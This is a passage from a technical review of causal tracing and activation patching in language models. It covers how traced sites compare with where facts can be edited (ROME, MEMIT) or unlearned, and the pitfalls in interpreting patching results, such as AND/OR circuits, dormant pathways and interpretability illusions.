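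SpiritLM's map was nearly identical to Llama 2's for written prompts. For spoken prompts, the average indirect effect was much weaker and more spread out, though some of it remained at the subject in both MLPs and attention. The researchers suggest that the model only partly connects speech to the recall mechanism it learned from text.

Some of the weakening may come from the measurement. A spoken name usually takes up more tokens than a written one, so restoring one speech token brings back less of the name. The study also reports absolute gains, which will be smaller if the model starts out less confident with speech. The audio was also imperfect. A speech recogniser got 19% of the words wrong, and proper nouns, which make up most of the subjects, were a known difficulty. Keeping only prompts that the model answered correctly or nearly correctly from speech reduces the problem with the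 audio.

Vision-language models are a clearer case because their accuracy varies along with their tracing maps. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 such models factual questions about things they had correctly recognised in pictures. Eleven did worse than their text versions, which were given the thing's name instead. They then traced five of the models and their text versions on 100 correctly answered questions each, adding noise to the image tokens or the name and tuning its strength for each model.

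One study used gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each module, a method called attribution patching. It multiplied the difference between each module's clean and corrupted outputs by the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the module's output, then took the absolute value. This takes much less computation than running every restoration, but it is accurate only if the effect is roughly linear, and the absolute value doesn't show whether a module helps or harms.

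All the text versions had an early site at the name and a later one at the last token. When given pictures, three models of the LLaVA type, which attach an image encoder to an existing language model, had only the later site. Their accuracy also fell sharply, for example from 30% to 19% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites and lost 0 and 2 points of accuracy respectively. Probes could identify the pictured object in the early layers of these two models, but only in the middle to late layers of the LLaVA models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the LLaVA models recognise the object too late for their early MLPs to recall facts about it.

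They tested this by copying the text version's early MLP outputs for the name into the LLaVA models, using questions that only the text version had answered correctly. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions. The inserted outputs may already contain the recalled fact, so the result shows that the later layers can use the fact, but not that the LLaVA models' own early MLPs would recall it if recognition came sooner. A similar delay might explain SpiritLM's weak early site, but the speech study didn't test for it.

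### How a model weighs an analyst's presentation

Tracing also works on tasks where no single answer is correct. *Trust, but Don't Verify* gave models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention rate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate. In one version, the analyst described a sensible method and gave valid statistics. In another, the method was the same but the statistics were impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. (The true interval would be about 73.3% to 76.7%.)

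Averaged over six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones when the analyst was the only dissenter. Yet Qwen 32B, the main model in the tracing experiment, identified the impossible interval 95% of the time when it reviewed the claim on its own.

The researchers added noise to the analyst's description of the method and statistics. They then restored one region of the text at a time, at each of Qwen's 64 layers, and measured how much the expected first digit of the estimate recovered. They used 224 prompts for each combination of three scenarios and three presentations. Restoring the presentation text helped most in the lower layers, and restoring the output position helped most in the upper ones. The change came at about layers 46 to 52. Restoring the surrounding conversation did almost nothing.

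The researchers compare this handover to factual recall, but much of it follows from the architecture. Restoring corrupted tokens near the bottom of the network undoes most of the damage on any task, and the late rise at the output position is unavoidable, as it is in GPT-2 XL. The depth of the crossover is an empirical finding, though it varied between models. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which the researchers traced in one scenario, the presentation text peaked at layers 10 to 15 and the output position began to rise at about layer 15. They suspect an unfamiliar prompt format caused the shift.

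Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical recovery curves. This fits the conclusion that the model doesn't check the numbers, but it is weak evidence because the two texts were almost the same, differing by two characters in the public health scenario. A separate analysis of each module's direct effect is more informative. It found no group of modules whose effect opposed the analyst's figure when the statistics were impossible.

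The presentation text mattered much less when other sources agreed with the analyst. This is partly expected, because the model could then get a similar estimate from the other messages.

The recovery measured for each region also depends on where the experimenter draws the boundaries. In a third version, the analyst used irrelevant technical jargon, and a fixed boundary split the jargon phrase in two. Restoring the first half moved the estimate further from its clean value, most clearly in the public health scenario, while restoring the second half moved it closer. The researchers attribute this difference to the split and don't interpret the halves separately.

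### Comparing the designs

These studies differ in almost every setting that can change a map:

| Study | Corruption | What the experimenter restores | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choe and colleagues | Noise, 3 standard deviations of subject embeddings | Attention or MLP outputs | Gain in probability |
| Lu and colleagues | Noise, 3 standard deviations of all embeddings, one draw | One block or expert, last prompt token only | Gain in logit difference |
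| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | Noise, 3 standard deviations of subject embeddings | One state, or modules in ten layers | Fraction of lost probability |
| Guo and colleagues | Mask tokens | Modules in one layer, ten layers or a chosen set | Fraction of lost probability |
| *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* | Noise scaled to the embeddings | States, attention or MLP outputs | Average indirect effect, log scale |
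| Venhoff and colleagues | Noise tuned for each model | Nothing (gradient estimate for each module) | KL divergence |
| *Trust, but Don't Verify* | Noise, 3 standard deviations, ten draws | One text region at one layer | Fraction of the lost change in expected digit |

The same settings can have different effects in different models, although a ten-layer window is as coarse in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, as it was in GPT-J. Filtering also gives each model its own set of facts. Lu and colleagues went through 390 CounterFact records for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral to find 256 usable prompts for each. A model that predicts more facts correctly will be tested on harder ones, which may have weaker or more scattered traces.

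Comparing peak heights between studies is therefore unreliable. Comparisons within one model are safer because the facts, noise and baseline confidence stay the same, so Choe and colleagues' contrast between attention and MLPs in Qwen is more trustworthy than any difference in effect size between Qwen and GPT-2 XL. Closely related models traced in the same study, such as SpiritLM and Llama 2 on written prompts or Dream and Qwen2.5, also make good comparisons.

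A stricter test across model families would use only facts that every model answers correctly, adjust the noise until each model loses a similar share of its confidence, and restore windows that cover the same fraction of each network. None of these studies did all three.

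## Whether tracing predicts where a fact can be edited

Causal traces vary with the noise, the measure and the window, so researchers have looked for a check that doesn't rely on tracing, and editing the model's weights seems to offer one. If the middle-layer MLPs recall a fact at the last subject token, then changing the weights of one of them should change the fact the model recalls, and changing weights elsewhere should work less well. Meng and colleagues made this argument when they introduced causal tracing, and built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test it.

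### Writing a new fact into one matrix

ROME changes only the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP, which it treats as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the vector that enters the matrix, and the value $Wk$ is the MLP's output. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, an experimenter needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

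The key is the average of the vectors that enter $W$ at the last subject token when the name follows various short random texts. Gradient descent finds the value. It searches for an MLP output that makes "Paris" likely when inserted at that token, but leaves the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. With $k_*$ for the key and $v_*$ for the value, the new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

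where $C$ describes how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The output for any other key $k$ shifts by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$, which is small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$. The update is "rank one" because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. After editing, the model preferred the new answer to the old one on 100.0% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose answer should have stayed the same, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer changed the answers to the edited prompts just as reliably, but lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4%.

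Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and edits generalised best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the MLP tracing peak around layer 17. They took this as confirmation that the traced MLPs store facts. Their follow-up method, MEMIT, spreads an edit over several layers. They compared five sets of layers, four in the traced region and one of late MLPs with low tracing effects, and the late set gave considerably worse edits.

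All of these comparisons average over many facts, and two averaged curves can peak at the same depth for unrelated reasons. For instance, an edit at the subject in a late layer has few attention layers left to carry it to the end of the prompt, wherever the original fact was stored. A stricter test is to check whether facts with a stronger trace at a given layer are also easier to edit at that layer.

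### The test fact by fact

Hase and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J. They took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. For each fact, they restored windows of five MLP outputs and recorded the largest share of lost confidence recovered at any token, which gave one tracing effect per layer. They also edited each fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score:

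$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises it from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.99.

Earlier editing work had favoured layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their strongest traces in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME still changed them. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, its default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

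At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions to the scores from all layers:

| What the regression used | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
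| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because most of the variance comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others. The spread of scores that Hase and colleagues report implies that edits at layer 28, the last layer, scored close to zero on average. Edits there score low because no attention remains after that layer to carry the new value to the end of the prompt. At the other layers nearly every edit succeeded, so there was very little variation for tracing to predict.

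This ceiling doesn't explain why tracing predicts edit success so poorly, however. Tracing accounted for only about a fiftieth of the 5.3% of variance that the choice of layer left unexplained. It also added little for scores with more room to vary. For success on paraphrases, layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the edited prompt, paraphrases and similar subjects, edits at a layer tended to score slightly worse for facts with stronger traces there.

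They also checked whether most facts might be spread over so many layers that an edit at any layer would reach part of them. For the 74 facts whose tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers, tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points to the variance explained. The main conclusion held with GPT-2 XL, another dataset, a ten-layer window, or the effect at the last subject token alone. It also held when MLP outputs were set to zero instead of adding noise, so the choice of noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatch.

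### Making the edit resemble tracing

Hase and colleagues designed four more editing tasks to narrow the gap between tracing, which restores a true answer in a damaged run, and ROME, which inserts a false answer into an undamaged one. They tried four methods on each task: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five adjacent layers. Their example prompt is about the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The last column shows how much more of the variance in rewrite score layer and tracing explained together than layer alone, for the method with the largest gain.

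| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit | Added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | clean | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | clean | Make the corrupted run's answer likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | clean | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | clean | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | noisy | Make "Spain" likely | 3.2 |

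Fact forcing has no practical use, but it closely resembles causal tracing because the model receives a noisy subject and the edit must restore the correct answer. Fact amplification also raises the probability of the correct answer, so the noisy input must account for most of the difference between the two. To some extent, then, the layers where a clean activation can repair the noisy run are also layers where changed weights can repair it.

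The match between tracing results and editing success is still weak. The 3.2 points came from fine-tuning five layers, where the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points even on this task. Ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer would still give better results.

### What the missing correlation could mean

One possibility is that tracing gives the wrong location, or at least an unreliable one for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, reports that three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, all with the answer "Paris", traced to layers 16, 12 and 20, while two about the Space Needle traced to layers 18 and 14. A measurement this unstable would correlate weakly with anything, including edit success. But these are only two subjects, and "remains the most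 iconic structure in" does not express quite the same relation as "is in the middle of".

Another possibility is that tracing correctly finds where a fact is stored, but an edit elsewhere can override it. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, so one MLP may be able to outweigh what several others add to the hidden state. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to. They admit this would be surprising, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

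If edits only override facts, traces of the old answer might survive in the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for prompts that bring the old answer back. For example, they edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to change the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. When they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the usual prompt, the model answered "Joe Biden" again. With ROME, the old answer came back in 38% to 62% of cases, depending on the type of added text. Attention heads in later layers carried the old answer to the last token.

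This is weaker support for overriding than it appears. Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases where such reversions occurred, so the percentages don't describe edits in general. All three types of added text were based on the old answer, and the one in the example names it. Attention may have copied the old answer from the prompt instead of retrieving it from an unedited part of the model.

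Hase and colleagues favour the third possibility, which is that tracing shows where a forward pass carries information about an existing answer, while editing depends on where a change of weights can best produce a different one. The fact-forcing result fits this reading, since tracing and editing results agreed slightly more when their inputs matched. It is also compatible with overriding, which would explain why so many places work for an edit.

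Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the last subject token, where ROME also works better on average than at other tokens. But if tracing and editing address different questions, a successful edit can't confirm or refute a trace, wherever the edit is made.

### Edits at random locations

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested the general argument on truthfulness, with attention heads instead of MLPs. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads, then added a fixed vector to each selected head's output to make answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected heads did far better, which looked like strong evidence that truthfulness was located in them.

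They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The selected heads now did about as well as all the heads trained together, but so did many random sets. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five matched the full edit, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. The original contrast between selected and random heads came from a weak editing method that suited the selected ones.

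Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone is little or no evidence of localisation. Meng and colleagues had a stronger case for ROME because they compared edits across layers and tokens. But they used only one editing method for this comparison, and the peak in editing success may partly reflect where that method works best. Wang and Veitch's result concerns truthfulness, a broad tendency that many heads might plausibly influence, so it doesn't show that single facts are equally easy to change anywhere.

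A cleaner test is to plant knowledge in known weights and then try to remove it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters about fictitious authors. For some of these authors, they updated only a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the hidden state. They then tried to erase that knowledge by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Even though the location was known exactly, updating the same vectors gave no significantly better balance between forgetting and keeping other knowledge with four unlearning methods (all p-values were above 0.3).

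Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. They planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, then measured how well each unlearning method targeted those weights, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a method given the location of the weights scored 0.915. The existing method still removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as the other.

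The informed method's advantage appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's details and checked whether the erased details came back. The fewest email addresses came back after the informed method, but for phone and driver's licence numbers it prevented recovery no better than the best existing method. Lee and colleagues did not run this kind of attack, so the two studies may have measured different things. Location may matter little for suppressing an answer but more for removing it durably. The informed method also used a different training objective from its closest rival, so its better location may not be the only reason it did well.

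Neither experiment tested causal tracing itself. In both, the planted knowledge was scattered at random through the network, so there was no particular layer for tracing to identify. Planting facts in the MLPs of a few chosen layers and then tracing them would be a more direct test.

### Looking for the lookup instead of the largest effect

The main defence of localisation also centres on durability. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that Hase and colleagues' result applies to methods that rank components by their effect on the output. They suggest that such methods favour the parts that extract a fact and turn it into a word. If an edit changes only those parts, the fact stays in the model and another kind of prompt can still elicit it.

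They therefore looked for the MLPs that add the fact to the hidden state. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, and then the MLPs that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned either these lookup MLPs, an equally large set of components chosen by causal tracing, or the whole model. The models were Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

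Editing the components chosen by tracing often worked no better than updating the whole model, which agrees with the findings of Hase and colleagues. Editing the lookup MLPs gave more robust results. When the researchers changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes and then asked multiple-choice questions, models with lookup edits gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited by any other method. The researchers then retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

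Probes gave similar results. After edits based on tracing, they could still decode the original sport from early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. This check is less independent than the multiple-choice test, because the researchers had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The retraining result also comes from only one task. On CounterFact, retraining recovered almost nothing after any of the edits, so it couldn't distinguish the methods.

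These results are evidence against choosing which components to edit by the size of their tracing effect. They fit better with the hypothesis that Meng and colleagues drew from their traces, because the lookup MLPs do what that hypothesis assigned to the early site. However, finding those MLPs required more than ranking components by their effect on the final answer.

### Choosing layers in newer models

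Researchers now often choose which layer to edit by testing edits at different layers. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) did this for Llama-3-8B because of Hase and colleagues' result, and found that layer 1 (the second of 32, counting from 0) worked best for both ROME and MEMIT. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes using gradients to choose layers, which takes less compute than testing them all.

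Tracing is still used to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traced Llama-3.1-8B, found a peak at layer 4, and chose to edit the six adjacent layers with the largest total effect. For Gemma-2-2B, *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10, where the results of freezing the MLPs and freezing attention differed most. It also compared eight candidate ranges on the same 1,000 facts.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers slight evidence in favour of tracing. In Gemma 3, editing the traced layers scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers. Choosing layers separately for each input scored 76.3. The traced layers were less than half a point ahead on the three standard measures, and behind on a fine-grained test of whether other knowledge stayed intact. The last three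 layers are also an easy baseline, and a fixed set of middle layers would have been a harder test.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapted MEMIT to two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and edited 500 facts at once, varying the token and layers used. Editing worked best at the last subject token, nearly as well at the first, and much worse at tokens after the subject. Early-to-middle layers gave the best results, but edits succeeded over a broad range of layers. The best layers overlapped with the layers identified by tracing but did not match them exactly, so the researchers chose layers by measuring edit success.

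Most CounterFact answers are a single token, and LLaDA and Dream handled those about as well as the left-to-right models did. On answers of several tokens, such as "Inter Miami", their success fell much more sharply than that of the left-to-right models. MEMIT had searched for its new value with the whole answer masked, but these models generate an answer through states where part of it is already visible. Including such states in the search recovered much of the lost performance. An edit can therefore fail because of how the new value was computed, even when the layer and token are well chosen.

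## What a restored prediction can and cannot show about mechanism

Researchers can't determine what a trace means from edits, so they have to interpret the restoration itself. Restoring a state can bring the right answer back even if the model doesn't compute the answer there, as two very small circuits show.

### Either part or both

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine three components, A, B and C, inside a much larger network. A and B feed into C, and only C connects to the output. In an OR circuit, C gives the right answer if at least one of A and B is clean, while in an AND circuit both must be clean.

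| A | B | OR circuit | AND circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | right | right |
| clean | corrupted | right | wrong |
| corrupted | clean | right | wrong |
| corrupted | corrupted | wrong | wrong |

Causal tracing starts with both A and B damaged and restores one of them. Restoring A brings the answer back in the OR circuit, where either part is enough, but not in the AND circuit, which needs both. If an experimenter instead starts with both parts intact and damages A, the OR circuit still works because B is intact, but the AND circuit fails.

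Let $f(a, b)$ be the model's confidence, with $a$ and $b$ equal to 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. The two scores for A are

$$\text{restoring} = f(1,0) - f(0,0), \qquad \text{damaging} = f(1,1) - f(0,1)$$

and the second minus the first is

$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) - f(1,0) + f(0,0)$$

This is the interaction effect from mediation analysis. It is 1 in the AND circuit, −1 in the OR circuit, and 0 if the effects of the two parts are additive.

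Restoring A tests whether its clean value is sufficient to recover the answer when the rest of the input is corrupted. Even if it is, restoring B might have worked too. Damaging A while everything else is intact tests whether its clean value is necessary, but doesn't show whether A could produce the answer without B.

Real models contain both OR and AND circuits. Backup heads form OR circuits, as do the duplicate sources of stated confidence in Magistral. A head that needs another head's output forms an AND circuit with it. Backups rarely compensate completely, so Heimersheim and Nanda expect that damage will still reveal most of the important components.

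Even full recovery doesn't mean the experimenter has found the whole circuit. Suppose four heads each add 1.0 to the logit difference and two others each subtract 1.0, for a total of 2.0. Restoring just two of the helpful heads recovers the full 2.0, even though the other four heads stay corrupted.

### Damaging two parts together

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used both tests to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They built one circuit from the connections that mattered when damaged and a second of about the same size from those that mattered when restored. They classed connections found only in the first circuit as AND, those found only in the second as OR, and those found in both as additive.

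As a check, the researchers removed one or two connections into the same component, repeating this 30 times for each component. With AND connections, removing two changed the output about as much as removing one, as expected if losing one already disables the gate. With additive connections, removing two changed the output much more than removing one. Removing a single OR connection did little, but that follows from how the researchers selected OR connections. Removing both is the informative test because it can reveal an effect that neither single removal shows, which helps avoid dismissing a component just because another can replace it.

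In the name-completion task, OR connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same known role, while AND connections usually came from heads with different roles. This agreement with earlier work supports the classification, but the classification depends on the sizes of the two circuits, because enlarging only one would make some additive connections look like AND or OR.

Causal tracing can miss AND circuits because restoring one component isn't enough when the prediction depends on several together. A single MLP in GPT-2 XL may recover very little because it depends on the clean output of its neighbours, which would also help explain why restoring ten MLPs together works much better.

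### Sufficient against which corruption

Restoring a part of the model may recover the prediction after one corruption but not after another. In a hypothetical example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" in response to this combination.

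If the experimenter replaces only "Nobel" with a random word, restoring the head's output is enough to recover the prediction. If the experimenter replaces both "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring that output does nothing, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring it also does nothing if only "Peace" is replaced, because the head is already delivering "Nobel". Comparing several corruptions shows which part of the input a component depends on and guards against generalizing from a single contrast.

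As a final test of a proposed circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using varied prompts and the opposite intervention, which is to corrupt everything outside the circuit and check that the model still gives the right answer. If it does, the answer doesn't depend on a component that the earlier experiments missed.

### Where information is present and where the model produced it

In the Nobel example with both words replaced, restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" even though the head stays corrupted. The saved value comes from a clean run, so it already reflects the head's effect. A hidden state reflects even more of the earlier computation, because it contains everything the model has added at that token so far, including information that attention brought in from other tokens.

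Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the states of all tokens at any one layer from a second prompt of the same length changes the output by exactly the total effect. Later layers get all their information about the prompt from those states. Since every layer gives the same full recovery, recovery does not show where the model computes the answer.

Restoring a single token is more selective, but it still shows only where information is available. Suppose attention has assembled a landmark's name at its last token by layer 5, MLPs in layers 6 to 15 look up the city, and attention in layers 20 to 25 copies the city to the end of the prompt. Restoring the token's state after any layer from 5 to 19 restores the answer. The state after layer 5 holds only the name, but restoring it gives the MLPs a clean name from which to look up the city. From layer 20, the effect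 falls because attention has already copied corrupted information. Neither end of this range shows where the lookup happens, so Meng and colleagues needed a separate test with frozen MLPs.

Path patching gives more detail about the route by letting a restored value reach only one chosen later component, while the others continue to receive the corrupted value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that look identical without it. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Restoring only the direct path from A to the output changes the output only in the second case.

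A restored state can also start a new computation. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas had two models solve school arithmetic problems step by step. They copied single hidden states from those runs to the end of a prompt that asked for only the final number. Without a copied state, LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems with that prompt.

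After a patch, LLaMA sometimes wrote out its working despite the instruction. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that full written solutions were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for bare answers. Patches from the first quarter of the original reasoning worked more often (33.6%) than those from the last quarter (22.0%), even though the model had usually not reached the answer that early. Many successful states therefore probably contained the start of a solution, or only a tendency to reason in steps, and the model computed the answer afterwards.

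### A random vector of equal length

Recovery could also come from the disturbance itself. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful LLaMA patches from 100 problems and rotated each copied state towards a random direction without changing its length.

| Cosine similarity to the original | Angle from the original | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0° | 100% |
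| 0.75 | 41° | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 33.3% |
| 0.00 | 90° | 20.7% |

The steady decline rules out disturbance as the main explanation, since a vector would have worked equally well at every angle if only its length mattered. The 20.7% is harder to interpret because the researchers drew the 100 problems from the full test set, and LLaMA may solve some of them without any patch. A random vector might also stop the model from following the instruction to give only a number, which would let it write out its working.

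A random vector is a lenient control in one respect, because it resembles no state the model produces and may do damage that a real state would not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends copying real but unrelated states as a control. If those also fail to restore the prediction, the experimenter can rule out that any well-formed state would have worked. The test of expert 69 in Qwen3 included this control, and copying the expert's contribution from a different fact had almost no effect.

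Researchers worried about unnatural activations before these studies. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some researchers preferred activations from other prompts because zeros and averages can lie too far from anything the model produces. But a real activation can still be unnatural in combination with the activations around it. Causal tracing places a clean state among corrupted ones, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that the two may be incompatible. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues (2026) showing that interventions can push states outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways.

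### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

The clearest examples of such pathways come from experiments that copy only part of an activation, usually its component along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

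The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but could change the output if it were not.

Suppose the network runs on $x = 1$, and an experimenter copies in the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on $x = 5$. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this part changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

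The patch produces exactly the intended answer without changing the unit that normally carries it, because variation in the ignored unit has activated the dormant one. Copying the first two units in full instead gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. The two prompts differed in the order of the names. The score was the share of the right name's lead that the patch removed, so a score above 100% means that the wrong name leads on average after the patch.

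| What the experimenter copies at layer 8, last token | MLP activations | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All values | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component along these directions, and copying all the MLP's values did not reproduce the effect. When the researchers removed the component of the hidden-state direction that does not affect the name-mover heads, most of the effect remained. They concluded that the hidden state carries the signal and the MLP direction is an "interpretability illusion". They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so such a result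 can reveal very little about what an MLP has learned.

In GPT-2 XL, they found similar directions that changed the answer to a factual prompt. They also showed that ROME edits act much like interventions along a single direction. An edit may therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had found weak effects.

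### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that such directions are facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for illusions also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector produces only 20% of the original effect.

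That figure applies only if the vector keeps its reduced length. When the vector is scaled back to length one, it produces the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected scaling to make the loss worse. But the dormant direction also produces the full effect when treated this way, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The test therefore can't identify the genuine direction in this network, and the objection holds there. GPT-2's MLP gives the test more information because its output has 768 dimensions.

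Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 small. The MLP patch removed 46.7% of the right name's lead but changed the top answer in only 4.2% of cases. A fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the lead between two names without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several components often share a signal, so a patch to one component that removes half the lead is significant even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

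For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer. Testing on held-out prompts would rule this out. The name experiment used held-out prompts with new names, places and sentence templates, so this criticism applies only to the factual experiment.

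Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing the effect of patching any learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. By that approximation, if one direction in GPT-2's MLP gives 46.7% and the whole MLP gives −8%, the remaining directions must contribute about −55%. In one experiment on movie reviews, DAS directions just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of the whole state. Across the tasks and models they studied, training DAS to match the total effect, instead of to maximize its effect, removed most of the excess.

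Ordinary causal tracing avoids this problem because it copies whole states or module outputs and trains nothing. The dispute matters more when researchers try to narrow a traced site to a single feature.

### What an average trace hides

A map averaged over prompts can show a sequence of steps that no single prompt follows. Suppose restoring early MLPs adds 12 points on only half the prompts, and restoring late attention adds 12 points on only the other half. The average map shows a 6-point gain at each site, as if the model always used one and then the other. Reporting how many prompts show gains at both sites would prevent this misreading.

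Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, examined individual traces as part of a wider challenge to the idea that MLP weights store facts. They repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with the original settings. Averaged over factual prompts, the results again showed an effect from MLPs at the early site and attention at the late site, but MLPs also had a weaker effect at the late site. Many individual traces didn't show this division. In one of Meng and colleagues' published examples, MLPs mattered at both sites.

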